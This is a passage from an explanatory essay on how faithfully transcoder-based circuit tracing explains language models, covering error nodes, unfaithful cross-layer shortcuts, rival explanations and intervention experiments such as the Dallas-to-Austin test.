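Averages over ordinary text can also hide the method's failures on particular prompts. The clearest example is the garbled request for password-stealing software, where error nodes kept the researchers from tracing the refusal back to the user's words.

Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising. Such text is rare in the CLT's training data, so the CLT is likely to reproduce the MLP outputs badly. The original model still processed the request well enough to refuse it.

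Physicists can tell from the pressure and temperature of a gas whether the ideal gas law will hold. A CLT fails on something like "text unlike the training texts", but there is no agreed scale for measuring that difference, so researchers have to build the graph and see how much of it consists of error nodes. That works well enough when the failure is as obvious as it is here. The method is also least reliable on unusual inputs, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which are among the cases that safety researchers most need to understand.

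### Are the errors noise or computation?

The MLP layer and the CLT are both fixed functions, so the same prompt always produces the same error. Error nodes therefore can't be random noise. How much harm it does to leave them unexplained depends on whether they contain information that the original model computes and uses.

An error can arise because the original model computed something that the CLT has no feature for, or because the CLT added something that the original did not compute. If the original output is 10 and the features produce 12, the error node is −2 and corrects the CLT's mistake. In that case the graph exaggerates the effect of the features, and a better search for concepts would find nothing missing from their inputs.

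Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's internal state that a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained. They could predict about half of this error vector from the internal state with a linear formula. They suggested that the predictable half contains features the autoencoder had not learned, and that the other half consists largely of errors the autoencoder itself introduces.

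Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how a model picks the verb in sentences such as "The girl that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girl", not "assistants". They compared sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and estimated how much the choice of verb would change if a node took its value from the other sentence. Some error nodes had a considerable effect, so their errors must vary with whether the subject is singular or plural, unlike noise unrelated to the sentence.

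They also found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream did much more damage than removing those for MLP and attention outputs. This is mildly encouraging for circuit tracing, whose error nodes stand for errors in MLP outputs. But the 50 percent agreement rate shows that these errors can still do a lot of damage when they occur in every layer.

The figure of one half does not carry over to transcoders, and the test behind it would need some changes to apply to them. If the internal state that a sparse autoencoder copies is a sum of concepts, a concept that the autoencoder missed remains in the error, and a linear formula can often recover it from the state. With a transcoder, a nonlinear layer stands between the input and the error. If the layer adds a vector only when the text is both in French and about cooking, and the transcoder misses this, the error need not be a linear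 function of the input. A closer equivalent to the autoencoder test would be to predict the error from the MLP layer's output, which is a sum of the vectors the layer adds.

More recent work on transcoders offers indirect evidence that some of the error has structure that features can capture. When Ameisen and colleagues increased the size of the CLT for the small model from 300,000 to 10 million features, the error fell while the number of active features per token stayed about the same. The larger CLTs thus used features to express some of what the smaller ones had left in the error. It is unclear how much more of the error even larger CLTs would capture, because the gains in the graph scores shrink as the CLT grows.

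The garbled request also suggests that the replacement model misses some computation. The original model identified the request as one to refuse, but the features on the garbled words account for very little of the computation at those positions. Some information may have gone straight from the tokens to later positions through attention. But the original model's MLP layers probably also helped interpret the request, and that computation is probably now in the error nodes.

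So at least some of the error is computation that the graph leaves out. We don't yet know how much is missing computation and how much is error introduced by the CLT, and the proportions may well vary between prompts.

### Much higher agreement in other models

Some results from 2026 look far better than 50 percent. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in the Qwen-3 family of openly available language models, using a separate transcoder for each layer. They studied systems that use a language model to store and update facts about a user and answer questions from them. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7 percent of prompts for both the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and the largest, with 14 billion. The match rate was 97.3 percent for two models in between.

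The test used 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, or 150 per model, so these rates correspond to 148 and 146 matches. The prompts follow fixed templates that include the beginning of the reply, which the model only has to continue. In one task the instructions allow only four answers: add, update, delete, or leave things as they are. This is a much easier test than predicting an uncertain word in a random passage.

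The choice of prompts alone could explain a gap of this size. For example, a replacement model might agree with the original on 99 percent of the prompts where the original is confident and 50 percent of those where it is unsure. It would then score 50 percent on a set of only unsure cases, like the one Ameisen and colleagues used, and about 97 percent (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5) on a set with 95 percent confident cases. Without results on a common set of prompts, we cannot tell which replacement model is better.

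It also matters whether the replacement model in the Qwen-3 test included the error terms, which Mao and colleagues do not specify. If it did, the two models would agree automatically, and we would learn nothing about the features from the test. The two models' output probabilities differed by extremely small amounts. The average KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, was between 0.0004 and 0.0026.

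Mao and colleagues found that removing the ten most important features for extracting or recalling facts had no detectable effect in the smallest model. They argue that poor transcoders cannot be the reason, because the replacement model agrees with the original on 98.7 percent of prompts. But transcoders could preserve the answer and still spread one step of the computation over so many features that removing ten makes no visible difference.

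Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested CLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Its image network divides a picture into patches, processes each patch at its own position, and collects the result at an extra summary position, which it uses to classify the picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the smaller-input version of the network, which uses fewer and larger patches, classified correctly with different parts of its MLP computation replaced:

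| Set of pictures | Original | Summary position only, all 12 layers | All positions, last 5 layers | All positions, all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |

When only the summary position is replaced, the original MLP layers still process all the patches, so those results are less impressive than they look. Replacing the MLP layers at every position lowers accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points. In this full replacement, separate transcoders for each layer did slightly better than the CLT on all three datasets, reaching 53.89 percent on CIFAR-100, for example. So the advantage that Ameisen and colleagues found for CLTs in the small language model does not hold everywhere.

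Accuracy is also different from agreement. Two networks can each classify 60 of 100 pictures correctly but share only 20 of those correct answers. Where the replacement scores slightly higher than the original, as it does in several columns, it has corrected some of the original's mistakes, and those corrections count as errors if the goal is to explain the original.

The CLIP results also confirm that the size of an error does not reliably predict its effect. On CIFAR-100, the fit is worst in layers 8 to 10, where the CLT captures about 86 percent of the variation in the MLP outputs, compared with at least 96 percent in the first layer. Yet replacing the last five layers, including layers 8 to 10, does not reduce accuracy. Accuracy falls when the replacement extends to earlier layers, whose errors pass through all the later layers.

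Coverage can vary just as much within one network. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains what activates one feature, rather than what produces the final image. In the pruned graphs, other features account for 84 percent of the input to features in the part of the network that processes text, but only 46 percent in the part that processes the image. For the image features, error nodes supply another 30 percent and the network's inputs 12 percent, while the rest is lost in pruning. Not all of the 30 percent is due to the transcoders, because the error nodes also include the effects of features whose own inputs Mazur and colleagues did not compute, to save time.

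## Can the replacement model be right for the wrong reasons?

Reconstruction errors and pruning leave computation out of the replacement model or its graph. But a replacement model could reproduce every output exactly and still compute it by a different mechanism. Suppose one program converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, while another looks up the answer in a table of whole degrees from 0 to 40. They agree on every whole degree in that range, but at 45 degrees only the first gives an answer, 113. Even at 20 degrees, where both give 68, it would be wrong to explain the first program's answer by describing a table.

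A graph could have no error nodes and a perfect replacement score and still describe steps that the original model never takes, because a wrong mechanism, unlike missing computation, may not show up as an error. Top-token agreement doesn't rule this out either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, and such a criterion cannot distinguish mechanisms that behave alike.

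A replacement model can be right for the wrong reasons because its two training losses reward only accurate outputs and few active features. Olah (2025) says in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. If a sparse autoencoder's features are readable and add up to the internal state, they are a valid description of that state, even if an awkward one to work with. A transcoder also describes how a layer computes its output, and that description can be wrong even when every output is right.

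The replacement model has to match the original after every layer, which gives some protection against being right for the wrong reasons. Olah illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Many different algorithms can sort a list, but two programs whose memory has the same contents after every step are probably running the same one. Within a single layer, however, a transcoder can still compute its output differently from the original.

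### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's example uses a function whose correct mechanism is known, the absolute value of each number in a list:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For x_i = −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. The "original model" in this experiment is a network with exactly these two neurons for each position in the list. In the training inputs, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the right features, two per position.

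Olah then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with copies of one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which adds

p · ReLU(s · (p·x) − b)

to the output. Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and s and b are learned constants. With the invented values s = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it writes p, which is the correct output. If one of the three numbers is zero, their sum is at most 2 and the feature stays inactive. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It would be faithful if the original model had memorized p, as language models probably do with some texts. But this original treats p like any other list.

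The transcoder learns the datapoint feature because of the sparsity penalty, which roughly counts active features. At p, the faithful solution needs three active features, one for each 1 in the list, but the datapoint feature can produce the same output by itself. Memorizing p therefore cuts the penalty to about a third on every copy of p. The three ordinary features then have to become inactive at p, or the output would be too large. Olah found this change when copies of p made up 5 percent of the data.

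Memorization requires both repetition and a sparsity penalty. A special feature for p helps only by reducing the penalty, and it would rarely do so if p were not repeated. When Olah varied both, the amount of memorization depended on their product. Both conditions can also occur in circuit tracing, because large collections of text contain many repeated passages, such as software licences, and transcoders for language models train under a similar penalty.

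### Matching derivatives

The datapoint feature gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to changes. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). With the values above, the datapoint feature's activation falls to 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so its output is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with all three numbers lowered instead of only the first.

The Jacobian records these responses. It is a matrix of derivatives that gives, for each input number and each output number, how fast the second changes with the first. For the first three positions at p, the two Jacobians are:

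| | Original | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Response of output 1 to inputs 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Response of output 2 to inputs 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Response of output 3 to inputs 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore adds a third loss to the training, the squared difference between the Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so this loss is 6. For a real layer, with thousands of inputs and outputs, calculating every entry would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead picks a random direction v and measures how differently the two outputs respond when the input moves in that direction, using ‖J_MLP·v − J_TC·v‖². For v = (1, 1, 1) the result is 12, and for v = (1, 1, −1) it is 4. The average over all eight combinations of signs is 6, the same as the full calculation.

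He compares Jacobians instead of weights because a ReLU layer's weights can change without changing what the layer computes. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the Jacobian. At any given input, the Jacobian is a sum of one contribution from each active neuron, so it reflects which neurons are active together there.

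In the toy model, the new loss removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three positions in p remained slightly inaccurate. Olah sees two complications for real models. A transcoder could game the loss with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would change its derivatives while barely affecting sparsity. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian contains one strong response that belongs to the concept and nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. Olah asks readers to treat all of this like preliminary results at a lab meeting, with low confidence.

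The Jacobians of transcoders for real language models do not match those of the original layers well. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the two in the small research model. The match seemed to get worse as they added features, even though larger transcoders usually reconstruct outputs better. One reason for the mismatch is that each active feature responds to the input along a single direction. A transcoder with 50 active features can therefore respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, in a space that typically has thousands. Lindsey and colleagues propose a replacement made of larger units that each transform many directions at once. This replacement matched the Jacobians substantially better.

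They also suspect that transcoders break some computations into too many pieces. For example, the "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku covers only one case of addition. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers in a geometric structure, where simple transformations can do the addition. Features like this then form something like the temperature table, which is correct for each case but doesn't contain the rule.

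### A shorter graph that skips steps

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which the correct completion is "Denmark". When each layer has its own transcoder, the graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapses them into features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

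Where the features only repeat "Copenhagen", collapsing them makes the graph more robust because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, one missing feature in a long chain can make it impossible to trace a path back to the prompt. But the graph with per-layer transcoders also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the original model also contains the chain. The per-layer graph alone cannot establish whether it does.

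The average path lengths given earlier, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, accompany a pair of graphs for a capital-city analogy of this kind. They measure how easy a graph is to follow. Some of the 1.4-step difference may be repetition and some may be computation, and the averages don't distinguish between them.

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show that a CLT can skip genuine computation. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

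(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1 and f and h are 0, so i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the XORs is true, i is 0.

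Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read the first layer's results, as the original neuron does. Someone who relied on the CLT would conclude that the answer doesn't depend on e, f, g and h, but cutting the connection between the two layers in the original network destroys the answer.

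Lange and colleagues trace this to the sparsity loss. Once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √4 = 2 instead of 4, and the tanh function flattens the penalty further. Features in four different layers would each add their own penalty. The loss therefore favours moving computation into early features, whether or not the original model does the computation there. Lange and colleagues suggested penalizing each layer's decoder vectors separately, but had not tested it. One commenter on their post reported trying this on Qwen 3 and seeing little difference in how active features were spread over the layers.

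CLTs for real language models show signs of the same tendency, although a lookup table for everything a language model might read would be impossibly large, while the toy network has only 16 possible inputs. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions grew steadily with depth.

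The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, the answer comes from one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs. The verb features also respond to lists of verbs in unrelated texts, so this graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorized detail. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its important features connect mainly to individual tokens, which suggests that the model memorized the passage. Lange and colleagues think the CLT is probably wrong here, but they acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table and that the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

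Another commenter wrote that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that two networks could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but an explanation of one would be false of the other. By this standard, a faithful surrogate has to go through the same steps as the original model as well as predict its outputs. This stricter standard applies to circuit tracing because circuit tracing aims at the demanding kind of understanding.

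### How many explanations fit the same network?

So far, a faithful explanation has meant one that describes the original's mechanism. This assumes that the original has a single mechanism that the available tests can identify. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR.

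They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that together compute XOR. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The same neuron can be described in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we set the cutoff at 1.5. Which description matters depends on how later neurons use its activation.

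Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are, and the other checks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". They then searched for neurons whose values correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps, and required that changing those values have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

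Larger networks had more rival explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

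These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. Many of the 85 circuits must also overlap, since a network with six hidden neurons has few entirely separate parts. But the matches for two different algorithms are a more serious problem, because the algorithms take different steps between input and output.

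Passing a test for circuits can also be weak evidence if the search for the circuit has enough freedom. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites studies in which similar pruning methods achieved good results on vision tasks using networks with random weights. These networks had learned no mechanism for the task, so the search must have created the circuits.

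Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it doesn't need to be if it helps people predict and control the network. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Those who want a single explanation need stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest candidate was not enough in their experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. A better criterion might require an explanation to account for every state of the network, with a causal justification for whatever is left out.

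Circuit tracing avoids part of this problem because, once researchers have a replacement model and a prompt, they calculate the graph's edges rather than choose among thousands of readings. But they still choose the replacement model, and the MIT licence example shows that two reasonable choices can lead to incompatible explanations. The pragmatic answer also has a limitation, because when two explanations predict equally well but disagree about the intermediate steps, a person who grasps one of them can use it to predict the network but has no grounds for claiming to know which steps the network took.

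### Are the features parts of the original model?

An explanation in terms of features would be better supported if the features corresponded to something in the original model. Researchers can check this directly in a network built with known components. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test in which transcoders reproduced such a network's outputs with a normalized error of only 1 percent. The vectors that the transcoders' features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is clearly better than the 0.465 that sparse autoencoders achieved, and far above what chance would give in a high-dimensional space. But it also shows that features can produce nearly perfect outputs while only partly resembling those of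 the original.

Nobody knows the true components of a trained language model, but its neurons certainly exist. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with those models' neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

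In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the share of features that were neuron features ranged from 6 percent in the smallest model to 37 percent in the largest. They were active so often that they accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. Early layers had few or none. The share also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. In transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 13 to 25 percent of activations.

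If so many features are nearly neurons, researchers might not need the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement from the original MLP layers by keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons for each token and setting the rest to zero. On its own, this sparsified MLP did badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. But with a trained linear correction added to each layer's output, the replacement's final probabilities were closer to the original model's than with transcoders. Transcoders still reconstructed each layer's output much better. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

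The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their correction was trained partly to match the final probabilities, whereas transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction and sparsity. A transcoder with a similar correction might also do better. The Jacobians provide separate evidence. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, sparsified neurons without any correction did at least as well as the full transcoder, so sparsity alone cannot explain the transcoder's low score.

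Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. If features are real parts of the original model, both transcoders should learn them. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 in one had a close counterpart in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. Many of the other features had stayed close to their random starting values. A second type of transcoder, which uses JumpReLU, changed more during training and had a substantial number of recurring features that didn't match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate these features further.

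These results support reading neuron features as real parts of the original model, although each feature corresponds to only some of what its neuron does, since it is typically active about a third as often. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron features involved in addition lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3 to 30.6 percent, which suggests that these features matter to the computation as well as resembling parts of it.

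It is unclear whether the remaining features stand for anything real. Superposition predicts that many concepts are spread over several neurons, so a feature can stand for something real without matching any single neuron. For instance, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder combines small groups of neurons into features that respond only to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found transcoder features for most of them, but almost no single neuron was specific to one phrase. They are unsure whether the original model represents these concepts as units or the transcoder assembled them.

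Their evidence on CLTs is more limited. In two publicly available CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons less. We would expect this if cross-layer shortcuts have no counterpart in the original model, but also if the features represent concepts that the original model builds up over several layers, with a few neurons in each.

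## What do interventions on the original model establish?

Circuit tracers answer the charge that their graphs may be false of the original model by treating each graph as a hypothesis and testing it with interventions, which are deliberate changes to the original model's internal states. Suppose a mechanic reads in the manual for a similar car that a certain fuse powers the radio. If the mechanic pulls the fuse and the radio goes off, then the fuse matters to the radio in this car, though the manual may be wrong about many of the car's other parts.

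If this reply works, the replacement model doesn't have to be right about everything, as long as the claims people take from it pass the test. So it matters which claims an intervention can test and how easily a false claim could pass.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the best-known test. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person probably would, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin".

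They first inhibited one group of features at a time, by pushing down its activations, and measured the effects elsewhere in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". The model's answers also changed in ways that fit the graph. It named other state capitals when "Dallas" was inhibited, and gave completions that were not capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

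To find features for California, they traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which the model completes with "Sacramento". They then ran the Dallas prompt again while inhibiting the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones. The original model answered "Sacramento", although the text still asked about Dallas.

| Claim | Do the Dallas experiments support it? |
|---|---|
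| Something inside the original model, between the prompt and the answer, affects which state's capital it names | Yes, since the answer changed to "Sacramento" |
| This intermediate step depends on "Dallas" | In part, though some of the effect on the "Texas" features may follow from how the experiment works |
| The route through Texas is the only one | No |
| The features are the original model's own parts | No |
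| The "Texas" features stand for Texas, and not for a group of Texan cities | No |
| The model answers other questions of this kind in the same way | Only for the few variants that the researchers tried |

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning through Texas coexists with "shortcut" reasoning, but we can't tell from the swap how much each contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas route raises the logit of "Austin" by 3 and a memorized route raises it by 2. If the swap removes the 3 and raises "Sacramento" by 6, the model outputs "Sacramento", but it would also do so if the Texas route had supplied only 1 of the 5.

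The swap also doesn't show that the original model has "California" as a separate part. The researchers activate the features by adding vectors to the original's MLP outputs, and the result shows that the original responds to those vectors. If the original spreads information about California over 40 neurons, a vector that shifts all 40 will work whether or not the model uses them as a unit.

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld raise a further problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. If a state is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso, it could stand for Texas or for the group of those three cities. The swap doesn't settle which, because replacing a group of Texan cities with a group of Californian ones could also lead to "Sacramento". It would help to check whether the same features are active when a text describes Texas without mentioning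 any city.

Another objection is that a strong enough push towards California might produce "Sacramento" by mere association. The inhibition results count against a simple version of this, since the model stopped naming capitals when the "say a capital" features were inhibited. The answer therefore depends on more than the choice of state. An experiment on rhyming poems tests a similar worry more directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it plans the rhyme in advance. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the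 intervention had simply forced a word on the model, we would expect it to work at other positions too.

### How to change a feature that writes to many layers

Intervening on a feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is complicated because the feature writes to several layers. The obvious method, changing the feature's contribution at each layer as the model runs, can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 2 to a number in the MLP outputs of both layer 1 and layer 2, and that in the original model the increase at layer 1 causes the one at layer 2. Removing the 2 at layer 1 already lowers the layer 2 output by 2. Removing another 2 at layer 2 lowers it by 4 in total.

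Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a technique they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers and a factor M by which to multiply the feature's activation.
3. For each layer in the range, they calculate what the MLP output would be if only this feature's contribution changed: y′_ℓ = y_ℓ + (M − 1) · a · W_dec,ℓ. Here y_ℓ is the recorded output, a the feature's activation and W_dec,ℓ the vector it writes to layer ℓ.
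4. They hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the later layers run as usual, with the attention patterns frozen.

If the recorded output is 10, the feature's contribution is 2 and M is −1, the new output is 10 − 2 × 2 = 6. The change can affect only the layers after the range, because the outputs of the layers inside it are already fixed.

Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a certain word. If the experimenter inhibits A, B falls almost automatically. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the edge from "Digital" to "say D" was 1.2. Setting "Digital" to zero lowers the preactivation of "say D" by 1.2, because the experimenter is repeating the multiplication that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say such direct effects are "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, and that agreement is guaranteed if the range ends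 at the layer where B reads its input. The real test is whether C and the word also change, because those indirect effects depend on the original model's later layers.

For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's actual answers as the most important evidence. When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell, but this may be partly or wholly a direct effect of the inhibition. The model's answer "Sacramento" is better evidence. The researchers activated features for California, not features for saying "Sacramento", so something in the model still had to get from California to "Sacramento".

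The toy network of Lange and colleagues shows how an unfaithful CLT could pass a test whose range is badly chosen. The CLT replaced the network's two-layer computation with a lookup table in layer 1. Suppose these two layers are the first two of a deeper model, and someone tests the CLT by setting the active lookup feature to zero. If the range covers both layers, the experimenter subtracts the feature's 1 from a layer 2 output of 1. The answer disappears, as the CLT predicts, but only because the experimenter removed it. If the range covers only layer 1, the original's second layer runs as usual. Unless the lookup feature also writes to the first layer's results, the second layer still outputs 1, which would count against the CLT.

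### How the experimenter's choices affect the result

Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect, because some ranges can hide a real effect. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features work mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and later, and a range that covers those layers stops these later features from reacting. But the largest of several measurements overstates the typical one, and in the toy network this rule would select the range that gives the false confirmation.

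Researchers also choose the strength of the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues often have to go beyond setting a feature to zero and use a negative multiple of its original activation before the answer changes. When they activate features that were inactive on a prompt, they often use values well above those the features normally reach. In the acronym example, multiplying "say _A" by −1 had only a minor effect on "DAG", and a clear effect required a factor of −5. They explain this partly by the number of features, since the "say _A" group contains one feature and the "say D_" group contains six.

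They suspect that large factors are necessary because the interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. For example, suppose the total support for "Austin" is 10, of which the "Texas" features supply 6, and error nodes and features left out of the intervention supply the other 4. Setting the "Texas" features to zero leaves 4, which may be enough to keep "Austin" in first place. Multiplying them by −1 gives 4 − 6 = −2, and the answer changes. But features that supply only 1 of the 10 can produce the same result if they are multiplied by −11, since 9 − 11 = −2. So the larger the factor has to be, the less of the original computation the chosen features probably account for.

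Large factors also put the model into states that ordinary text may never produce. A feature's activation is normally zero or positive, so a factor of −5 gives the original model a vector that the feature never writes in normal use. If the answer changes, the model is sensitive to that vector, but it may not use the vector this way on the unaltered prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that swaps in the Dallas prompt needed larger injections when the replacement for Texas was not a U.S. state, and they suggest that the features for such replacements fit less naturally into the mechanism.

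In an arithmetic example, interventions had the predicted effect on the graph's paths but not always on the model's exact answer. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for numbers ending in 6, the features on the last-digit path became weaker while those on the size paths stayed mostly intact, which supports the separation between the two kinds of path. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

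Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies "very coarse". They mostly change whole groups of features and check whether other groups and the answer move in the expected direction, whereas the graph implies a number for every feature at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But they say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. We therefore can't infer from a high rate of confirmation among those cases how often a graph for a new prompt would pass the same tests.

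### Testing every feature in a graph

To get a less selective picture, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and removed every feature in each graph, one at a time. They measured how much each removal changed the original model's output probabilities and compared this with three predictors of a feature's importance. The best predictor was the feature's total influence in the graph, along paths of any length, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. This is good evidence for the method because the effects were measured on the original model's output and because including longer paths improved the prediction. We would not expect those paths to help if they were mostly artifacts of the replacement model.

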